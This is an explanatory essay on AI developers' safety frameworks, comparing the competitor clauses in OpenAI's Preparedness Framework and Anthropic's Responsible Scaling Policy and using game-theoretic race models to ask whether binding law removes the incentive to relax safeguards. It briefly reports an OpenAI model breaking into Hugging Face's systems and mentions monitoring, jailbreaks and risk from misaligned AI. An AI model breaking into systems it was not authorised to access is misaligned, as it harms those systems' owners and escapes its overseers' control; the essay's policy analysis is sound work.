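# Can binding law stop AI developers from lowering their safety requirements to match rivals?

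## How developers' safety requirements came to depend on their rivals

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each publishes a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and the protections it will apply if a model has them. Both frameworks also contain competitor clauses, provisions that make some of the company's own requirements depend on what competing developers do. The reasoning behind these clauses is partly commercial. Protections take time, staff and computing power, so a developer that applies them may fall behind one that does not.

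In theory, if the law held every developer to the same safety requirements, none would fall behind by meeting them, so none would have reason to lower its own standard to match a rival's. How well this would work depends on the companies' own policies, and the clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic work in nearly opposite ways.

### What a safety framework contains

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which its developer must apply specified safeguards. These are filters that stop the model from answering certain requests, monitoring of how people use it, and security against theft of its weights (the trained parameters needed to run a copy).

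Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and the more dangerous Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High in the first area, for example, if it gives someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well. If OpenAI has not yet worked out what safeguards would meet the Critical standard, it promises to halt further development.

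OpenAI assesses its own models. It runs automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, reads a second report on the planned safeguards, and then recommends release or asks for more work. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside experts take part when OpenAI invites them.

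Anthropic has a similar arrangement. It calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, voluntary. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees have a say in who sits on the board. So each company writes its rules, applies them, and can rewrite them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws that impose related duties on developers, and Anthropic meets duties such as California's in separate compliance documents.

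In August 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models under development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power. A competitor without such monitoring can use that computing power for training or serving customers.

### OpenAI's permission to lower its safeguards

OpenAI's competitor clause is section 4.3 of its framework, "Marginal risk". Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools. The section covers what happens if another developer releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. Anyone who wants dangerous help could then get it from that developer, so OpenAI's filters would protect the world less than before. In that case, OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of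 safeguards" it requires in the area concerned.

The word "could" means that OpenAI is allowed to do this but does not have to. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the event has occurred, so a forecast would not be enough. OpenAI does not explain what counts as rigorous confirmation, and it would often be hard to get. Outsiders can test what a rival's model refuses, but they mostly cannot see the rival's monitoring, its checks on customers or the security around its weights.

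Once OpenAI has its confirmation, three conditions still apply. One is that OpenAI must assess that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The comparison is with a world that already contains the rival's poorly protected model, so the worse the rival has behaved, the easier this condition is to satisfy. It could still prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards in some cases. If the rival's model is expensive, obscure or available in only one country, a weakly protected model from OpenAI could add a good deal of risk, because OpenAI's products reach an enormous public.

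OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Of the three conditions this is the one that outsiders can check most easily.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to back up that claim, which it says is to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. The condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it sets no minimum level of protection. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still be more protective, and the only remaining limit would be its own assessment of overall risk. Section 4.3 names no outside body that has to agree with that assessment.

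Section 4.3 lets OpenAI change its safeguards but not the threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biology stays the same because it measures the help a model gives "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out.

Suppose a rival releases an unprotected model in 2026 that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and OpenAI's next model can do the same. OpenAI's model is High because it helps a novice much more than the tools of 2021 did. But it gives no extra help compared with the tools of 2026, which include the rival's model. If OpenAI measured against whatever is currently available, the rival's release alone would take OpenAI's model below the threshold, and OpenAI would owe no High safeguards and have nothing to acknowledge. Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, the model stays High whatever others release, and OpenAI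 has to make a visible decision if it wants to protect the model less.

Anthropic uses the same approach in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

The 2021 baseline does not apply to every threshold. OpenAI's thresholds for AI research use 2024 instead, and its High threshold for cyberattacks names no year. A model reaches that threshold if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up cyber operations, and "existing" could be read as existing today. If a rival's tool had already removed a bottleneck, OpenAI's model could then stay below the threshold. Against that reading, OpenAI's criteria, which it partly credits to Meta's Frontier AI Framework,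 require the harm to be "net new" before it tracks an area of capability, and its example of the comparison uses the tools available as of 2021. Still, the wording for cyberattacks is looser than the wording for biology.

Section 4.2 is easier to overlook and may matter more in practice. It lists what the Safety Advisory Group weighs when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The factors include the model's capability, the risks that follow from it, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate that baseline, the group reviews other developers' models that have crossed the thresholds, and any public evidence of how those developers protect them.

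Rivals therefore enter into ordinary release decisions, without the conditions in section 4.3. Under section 4.2, the group needs only public evidence, and OpenAI need not announce anything or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The two sections may be meant to work together, with section 4.2 listing what the group considers and section 4.3 governing deliberate reductions in the requirements. But OpenAI attaches no number to "sufficiently minimize". If the baseline is high enough, safeguards might pass that would have failed had rivals been more careful, and OpenAI could truthfully say its requirements had not changed. It does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, so a careful reader might be able to tell whether rivals affected a decision.

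### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dates from September 2023. In the notes to the October 2024 version, the company restated a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It replaced that approach in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The catastrophic risk to society depends on all developers together. If one pauses to build protections while others continue without them, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that sentence in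 July.

Anthropic's new policy lists two sets of protections for each threshold. The first set is Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other developers do. The second is its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two columns are close for some thresholds. On weapons that are already known, Anthropic expects to continuously meet its own recommendation for the industry. The columns differ more at the threshold for automated research, where AI does or greatly accelerates the work of top research teams. The industry recommendation there is that a developer should be able to argue strongly that nobody, including a team backed by a major state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. The same should hold for the developer's own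 staff, including the chief executive.

For that threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical AI development inside the company, assess its models' behaviour systematically, get better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, and publish the results with outside review. It could do all of this and still fall short of the standard in the other column. Anthropic concedes that it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

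A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap turns plans of this kind into dated goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals and not hard commitments. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September, and removed the goal from the roadmap two weeks later. The goal was specific and Anthropic met it early, but Anthropic had chosen the goal itself and also judged whether it had been met.

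### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic only partly gave up on the industry recommendations. In Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", it promises to follow them, or something similar, if its rivals are in a certain position.

Two of the three commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the automated-research threshold. Under version 3.4, models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if AI progress is running at double its earlier rate, automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration is likely.

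"Double" here means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one.

The scenario that Anthropic calls "Anthropic in the lead" applies when it has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of the industry recommendations. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This fits the reasoning behind the rewrite, since a developer that is far ahead can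 stop without letting a competitor take the lead. But delay also weakens the commitment, because each month reduces the lead on which it depends.

"Competitors have strong safety measures" covers a closer race. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can. The commitment therefore doesn't apply if even one of these competitors can't make such arguments.

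Under "general upleveling," which applies at any level of capability, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. This effort would not necessarily involve delaying anything.

All three commitments push Anthropic towards stricter safety requirements, and Appendix A contains nothing like OpenAI's permission to lower them. But Anthropic's requirements still depend on its rivals, because neither commitment to delay applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model and a competitor close behind cannot show that its own model is safe. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for the rewrite. In that case, the company plan still applies, as does a passage added in version 3.1 in April 2026, which says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases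 the appendix does not cover. Anthropic called the changes in that version mostly clarifications.

Uncertainty about rivals also makes a delay less likely, because both commitments to delay require clear or strong evidence about other companies. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information and will have to use its judgement.

If Anthropic finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must compare itself with its competitors in one of its regular Risk Reports. The report must also explain how that comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and state what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Normally, only the chief executive and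 the Responsible Scaling Officer need to approve it.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event that matters | A rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all close rivals are demonstrably careful, or a rival has a better protection that Anthropic could afford |
| Effect | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Anthropic must do more; if no scenario applies, its company plan stands alone |
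| Evidence | Rigorous confirmation that the event has occurred | Clear or strong evidence, otherwise best judgement |
| What the public learns | OpenAI acknowledges the change and shares information to support it | A comparison with rivals in the Risk Report, if Anthropic relies on marginal risk |
| Who decides | OpenAI; section 4.3 names no particular body | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
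| Reference year | 2021 for biology, 2024 for AI research | 2023 for novel weapons |

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics have treated the February rewrite as a retreat. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included it in a list of Anthropic decisions that he finds hard to reconcile with the company's reputation for caution. The blogger Zvi reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Its entry on the rewrite, version 3 of the policy, says that it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with his own list, which includes California's safety law SB 53, very aggressive filtering of biological questions, the delay of a model called Mythos, and support for export controls. Zvi accepts that these were substantial sacrifices for the company, but thinks other considerations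 forced several of them.

Calvin seems to be right about the wording. In 2024 Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but since February 2026 it has said that it cannot promise this for the most dangerous models unless its rivals are in the right position. Amodei's list addresses a different question, whether Anthropic makes expensive choices for the sake of safety, and is some evidence of what it would do under pressure. The 2024 commitment was supposed to settle that in advance.

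Anthropic's better defence is in the policy itself. If pausing alone would mostly let less careful companies take the lead, then keeping a promise to do so would not help, and withdrawing the promise early is more honest than breaking it in a crisis. But any developer can argue this way, since each can see itself as the responsible one whose absence would make things worse. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic withdrew its commitment in anticipation of a situation that, by its own account, had not arisen. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable protection.

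Both sides can agree that, in the text, Anthropic says the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, and says countries should harmonise their rules.

### Changes since August 2026, and whether anyone has used a clause

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI announced new safeguards on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, after one of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of cyberattack capability.

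Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first Critical model. OpenAI had written in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The update does not seem to have come in time, since *Path to Astra* refers readers to the older page on the framework. On 5 November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical under its framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The rating does not prove that version 2 is still in force, since a new version could keep the same labels, but there is no sign of a replacement.

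OpenAI has meanwhile made a public request based on the thinking behind section 4.3. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report of 1 December, describes the company's call for common safety rules among leading developers. Each developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing the next capability threshold, so that cautious companies do not lose out commercially.

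Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, dated 8 July, was still the latest in mid-November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, checked the company's policy page on 12 November and found nothing newer than its August risk report. Another report may follow, since ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promising a report on how well the company is meeting its policy.

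Neither company appears to have publicly invoked its clause. One condition of using section 4.3 is that OpenAI publicly acknowledges doing so, and no such acknowledgement has been found. OpenAI's announcements in the second half of 2026 were about adding protections. Nobody outside the company can tell how much weight its committee gives to rivals under section 4.2.

Anthropic would have to disclose any reliance on marginal risk in a Risk Report. The chapter on misaligned AI in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on eight claims about Anthropic's own models, threat analysis and protections, none of which involves a comparison with competitors. METR, an outside evaluation group, reviewed another chapter and agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. A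 developer that can say its models are safe in absolute terms does not need to argue that its competitors' models are worse.

Appendix A is closer to applying. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the automated-research threshold in July. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline, against a threshold of 2, but that most of the researchers concerned at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. The next day it told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models".

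The status of the appendix is therefore unclear. Its two commitments to delay depend on whether a highly capable model exists or is imminent, and on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or when it expected them. It said only that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Anthropic has since slowed down somewhat, for other reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking by itself. The company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no safety incident had prompted it, and the news report does not connect it with Appendix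 A. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, though the same essay recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

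## The argument that a common rule removes the incentive

The longer wait that Amodei recommends would hurt Anthropic much less if its rivals had to wait too. This may partly explain why the company has promised a shorter wait. Advocates of AI legislation reason the same way about safety requirements in general.

Anthropic (2025) used this argument when it endorsed California's SB 53, then still a bill. It wrote that developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" without the bill, and that the bill would have them compete on a level playing field. A California State Senate press release from the bill's author, Scott Wiener, also uses the phrase "level playing field" and describes SB 53 as writing the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

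Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers relax their safety requirements because rivals who relax gain on them.
2. A common binding rule removes that gain.
3. Existing laws are common binding rules.
4. Those laws reach the rivals that matter.

If all four premises are true, a developer has no competitive reason to use or even have a competitor clause. The first two concern incentives in general and the last two concern particular statutes, so someone can accept that an ideal law would work and still think that no existing law does.

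### Three reasons to relax

The word "gain" in the first premise covers several things, and a law deals with some of them better than others.

Lost revenue is the most familiar incentive to lower safety requirements. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then working at OpenAI, list the disadvantages of careful development for a company. It has to pay for testing and for research into the effects of its systems, and it may have to give up some lucrative products. It may also reach the market second, after a rival has hired the scarce researchers and signed up customers who find it costly to switch. They admit that arriving first is not always an advantage, since a later entrant can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. Companies are under less pressure to relax their requirements when the advantage of arriving first is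 smaller.

A common rule addresses this motive. If every competitor must run the same tests and apply the same filters, customers cannot get a less restricted product by switching.

The second motive for lowering requirements is the belief that a safeguard achieves little once a rival offers the same capability without it. This marginal-risk reasoning is behind OpenAI's competitor clause, and it can persuade a developer even if keeping the safeguard would lose it no customers. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with the alternatives already available, so a developer that lowers its requirements for this reason may be guessing how much risk it adds.

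A law removes this motive only if it binds the rival with the unprotected model. If the law doesn't cover the rival, it can force a covered developer to keep its filter on biological questions, but it can't make the filter more useful, so the developer will still believe the safeguard is pointless.

Some developers also want to stay at the frontier in order to influence it, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for its February rewrite. If the law holds everyone at the frontier to the same standard, no developer loses its place by complying. But if one frontier developer isn't covered, the law makes the worry about falling behind worse, because the others can no longer lower their safety requirements to keep up and may come to see the law itself as the obstacle.

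A common rule can also make some safeguards cheaper. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models secure their weights against the strongest plausible attackers that are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another.

### A game between two developers

The second premise is easiest to examine with numbers. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to keep or relax their safety requirements. The invented figures below show what each outcome is worth to A and B, with A's value first.

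| | B holds | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 100, 100 | 70, 120 |
| **A relaxes** | 120, 70 | 90, 90 |

If B holds, A gets 120 by relaxing and 100 by holding. If B relaxes, A gets 90 by relaxing and 70 by holding. A gains 20 by relaxing in either case, so relaxing is its dominant strategy. The same is true for B. Both therefore relax and get 90 each, although they would have got 100 each if both had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't help, because A does better by relaxing even if A is certain that B will keep its word.

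Now suppose a law penalises any developer that relaxes its requirements. If the expected penalty is 25, A gets 95 by relaxing against a rival that holds, which is less than 100, and 65 by relaxing against a rival that relaxes, which is less than 70. Any expected penalty above 20 makes holding the better choice for both developers, whatever the other does. Both then hold, so neither pays the penalty, and each gets 100 instead of 90. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law that would penalise it for relaxing, because it is better off when both developers are bound.

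The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. For it to exceed 20, the penalty has to be above 80 if the chance is one in four, and above 400 if it is one in twenty. The penalty could be a fine, an order to withdraw a model, or the loss of government contracts.

Askell and colleagues write that regulation either removes the option to underinvest in safety or makes underinvesting more expensive. They note that drug companies also profit from speed but don't race to the bottom on safety. They think this is most likely because regulation, liability and the market already make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure. They also compare the self-regulation schemes of the US nuclear power industry and the chemical industry. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can impose sanctions.

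In an experimental AI race, people were more likely to choose an unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose in each round between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe moves raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the fullest statistical models, with 338 participants, the odds of choosing the unsafe move were a little under twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Falling behind also seemed to push people towards unsafe moves, although that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two models.

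This is only modest support for the first premise. The participants were not running companies, and the researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis after the data had failed to support their pre-registered hypotheses. One of those hypotheses, which bears on the second premise, was that participants would make fewer unsafe moves when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%. The researchers found no significant difference. A fine, like a setback, is a private loss attached to the unsafe choice, so developers in a race may respond to penalties less than the arithmetic suggests.

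### When confidence in the rival is enough

A small change to the payoffs produces a different problem.

| | B holds | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 100, 100 | 70, 95 |
| **A relaxes** | 95, 70 | 80, 80 |

If B holds, A now gets more by holding (100) than by relaxing (95). If B relaxes, A gets more by relaxing (80) than by holding (70). This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Both holding and both relaxing are stable outcomes, and which one the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. A company might have payoffs like these if it thinks a disaster is likely enough that a small commercial lead isn't worth the extra danger.

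If A thinks B will hold with probability p, A expects 70 + 30p from holding and 80 + 15p from relaxing, so holding is better only if A is more than two-thirds confident that B will hold. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 70 + 30p from holding and 90 + 30p from relaxing, so relaxing is better however confident A is.

A much weaker law can be enough in an assurance game. An expected penalty above 10 makes holding the better choice whatever B does, and a penalty of only 4 lowers the confidence A needs that B will hold from 67% to 40%. A law with no penalty for relaxing could also succeed if it let each developer see reliably what the other was doing. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors makes the most sense in this kind of game.

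In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that the level of risk can determine which game developers are playing. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop. The further the leading firm gets ahead of a rising safety threshold, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start together at the threshold cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the assurance game. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. Faster progress on safety also favours pacing.

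Developers' statements that they would keep their safety requirements if rivals did are weak evidence of what they would do. A company in a prisoner's dilemma has an incentive to lower its requirements even if its rival doesn't, but it gains if the rival keeps its own, so it has a reason to make the same claim.

### A rival outside the law

The fourth premise fails if the law doesn't cover an important rival. The prisoner's dilemma can illustrate this with a third developer, C, that the law can't reach. In the original game, relaxing adds 20 to a developer's own payoff and takes 30 from its rival. In this version, relaxing still adds 20 but takes 15 from each of the other two developers.

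| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law, all relax | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Law covers all three, all hold | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Law covers A and B, who obey | 85 | 85 | 120 |
| A breaks the law, before any penalty | 105 | 70 | 105 |

An expected penalty of 25 still deters A, which would have 80 if it broke the law and 85 if it obeyed. In this version, an uncovered rival doesn't make the law harder to enforce. But A and B now have 85 each, when they would have 90 without the law. Both would therefore gain if the legislature repealed it, even though neither gains by breaking it.

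That supports the common claim that companies under a binding rule will lobby against it, but some would lobby for other changes that benefit them more. Repeal is worth 5 to A, while extending the law to C is worth 15. An exemption for A alone would be worth 20, at the expense of the others. If C is in a country that will never cooperate, the law can't be extended to it.

The value of repeal also depends on which rival A fears most. Suppose that A loses 25 if B relaxes but only 5 if C does. A would then have 90 after repeal, compared with 95 under the law, because the law protects it from its main competitor. If the losses are reversed, A gains 15 from repeal. Two American companies that compete mostly with each other could therefore keep supporting a law that doesn't bind a foreign rival.

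According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. An industry group opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. The cut fits the idea that a common rule shifts the pressure to weaken safety requirements onto the legislature, although legislators can have their own reasons for amending a bill.

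The pressure to break the law may also come back. In these payoffs, relaxing is worth 20 to A whatever C does. If A is losing customers to C and could win them back by relaxing, then relaxing might be worth 35, and an expected penalty of 25 would no longer deter it. People in the experiment tended to take more risks when they fell behind, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

### What models of AI races add

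Simple games treat safety as a choice between two options and leave out how many companies are racing, how much they know and how dangerous the technology is. Formal models of AI races include these factors.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race, then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is low, cutting corners helps a team more than skill does. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

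Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it, where e is its enmity toward the other teams. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

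Armstrong and colleagues don't model a law, but one can be added to their equations. If a law fixes both teams' safety at 0.8, each still wins half the time and the chance of disaster drops from 50% to 20%. If the law binds only one team, the other's best choice is about 0.69, and the chance of disaster is about 27%. The unbound team is less careful than the law would require but more careful than it was in the open race, because its rival has raised its safety level. A law that covers only some developers can therefore bring much of the benefit, at least in a model where careless developers fear their own disasters.

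Their most surprising result is that when teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows its rival is close has more reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for laws that rely on disclosure. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time. The kind of information may also matter. In the assurance game, A needs to know whether B is keeping its safeguards, which need not reveal how close B is to winning, although in practice a safety report usually reveals something about both.

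Regulation can also be unnecessary or harmful, depending on the level of risk. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which careless teams move faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. Suppose careless teams are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and the prize can be won soon. Two careless teams then earn 1.5 times as much per round as two careful ones, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so teams are better off if everyone is careful once the risk of disaster exceeds one-third. But a careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, and teams copy what succeeds, so carelessness spreads whenever the risk is below about 78%.

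In the model, regulation makes everyone better off when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams are careful without it, and below 33%, regulation is a loss. Adding teams raises the upper limit, so regulation is useful over a wider range of risk. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, teams can be more careful than is good for them when the risk is low.

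The lower limit is the most doubtful part because the model measures welfare as the average payoff of the racers and leaves out everyone else. An engineered pandemic would mostly harm people outside the race, and counting them would justify regulation at risks far below one in three. Han and colleagues also assume that a regulator can tell roughly where a race lies, which they say is difficult for a new technology.

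This difficulty led some of the same researchers to propose an alternative to a common rule. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), teams choose whether to commit to safe development. The commitment stands only if all parties agree, and only teams that commit and then break their word are punished. In the paper's short-race model, this works better than punishing all risk-taking, because teams can still take risks openly when the risks are worth taking. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds a similar advantage in rewarding safe teams. But the freedom not to commit is worth much less to society when the potential victims are outsiders, because a team that declines the agreement and continues unsafely goes unpunished.

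Gan asks how much of the danger comes from competition. His model follows three developers from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing developers reach that point in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on the share of computing power that goes into research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, the others slow down partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

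The effect of a common rule depends heavily on what it regulates. If a law did not limit speed but made every developer use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord may reduce risk through better safety work, but developers still gain as much from speed as before.

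Each developer also bears only part of the harm its speed may cause, so it would go too fast even without a prize to win. In Gan's main case, removing the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That share is 69% if full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. The shares fall to 65% and 44% when Gan averages over the order in which the two causes, the prize and the harm that falls on others, are removed.

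Gan took his starting figures, including the 75%, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he set the strength of competition so that his developers race as fast as he assumes they do. His percentages therefore illustrate how a common rule could work and are not forecasts. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models mostly assume winner-takes-all arms races, whereas several advanced AI systems might coexist. A smaller prize for coming first would reduce the pressure to relax safety requirements, so a smaller penalty would be enough to offset it.

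### Four tests for a law

These games and models suggest four questions to ask of any actual law.

First, a common rule has to cover the rivals behind each motive for lowering safety requirements, and these may be different companies. For lost revenue, the rivals are companies that sell to the same customers, and for influence, they are other developers at the frontier. For marginal risk, the rival could be anyone who makes the same dangerous capability available, including a group that gives its model away.

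The second is whether the law fixes the substance of the safeguards or only the procedure. Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier bill. Such a law can create a self-written obligation, a legal duty to publish and follow a safety framework whose content the developer writes. A developer then faces a penalty for breaking its framework, but if it may freely rewrite the framework, it can relax its requirements without penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer willing to relax openly would still gain 20 under such a law. In the assurance game, the law might be enough, since each developer could see what the other had promised and expect it to comply.

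The third is whether the law lowers its requirements when a rival relaxes. Doing so can restore the incentive to relax, even though it seems reasonable to excuse a developer from safeguards that no longer protect anyone. Suppose the law waives its penalty of 25 whenever a rival has already relaxed. If the rival holds, a developer still does better by holding, with 100 against 95. If the rival has relaxed, the developer now gets 90 by relaxing and 70 by holding. Without the waiver, the rule worked whatever the rival did. With it, the developers are in an assurance game, and both may end up relaxing. If the waiver also applies when a rival outside the law's reach relaxes, a single careless developer abroad would be enough to release everyone.

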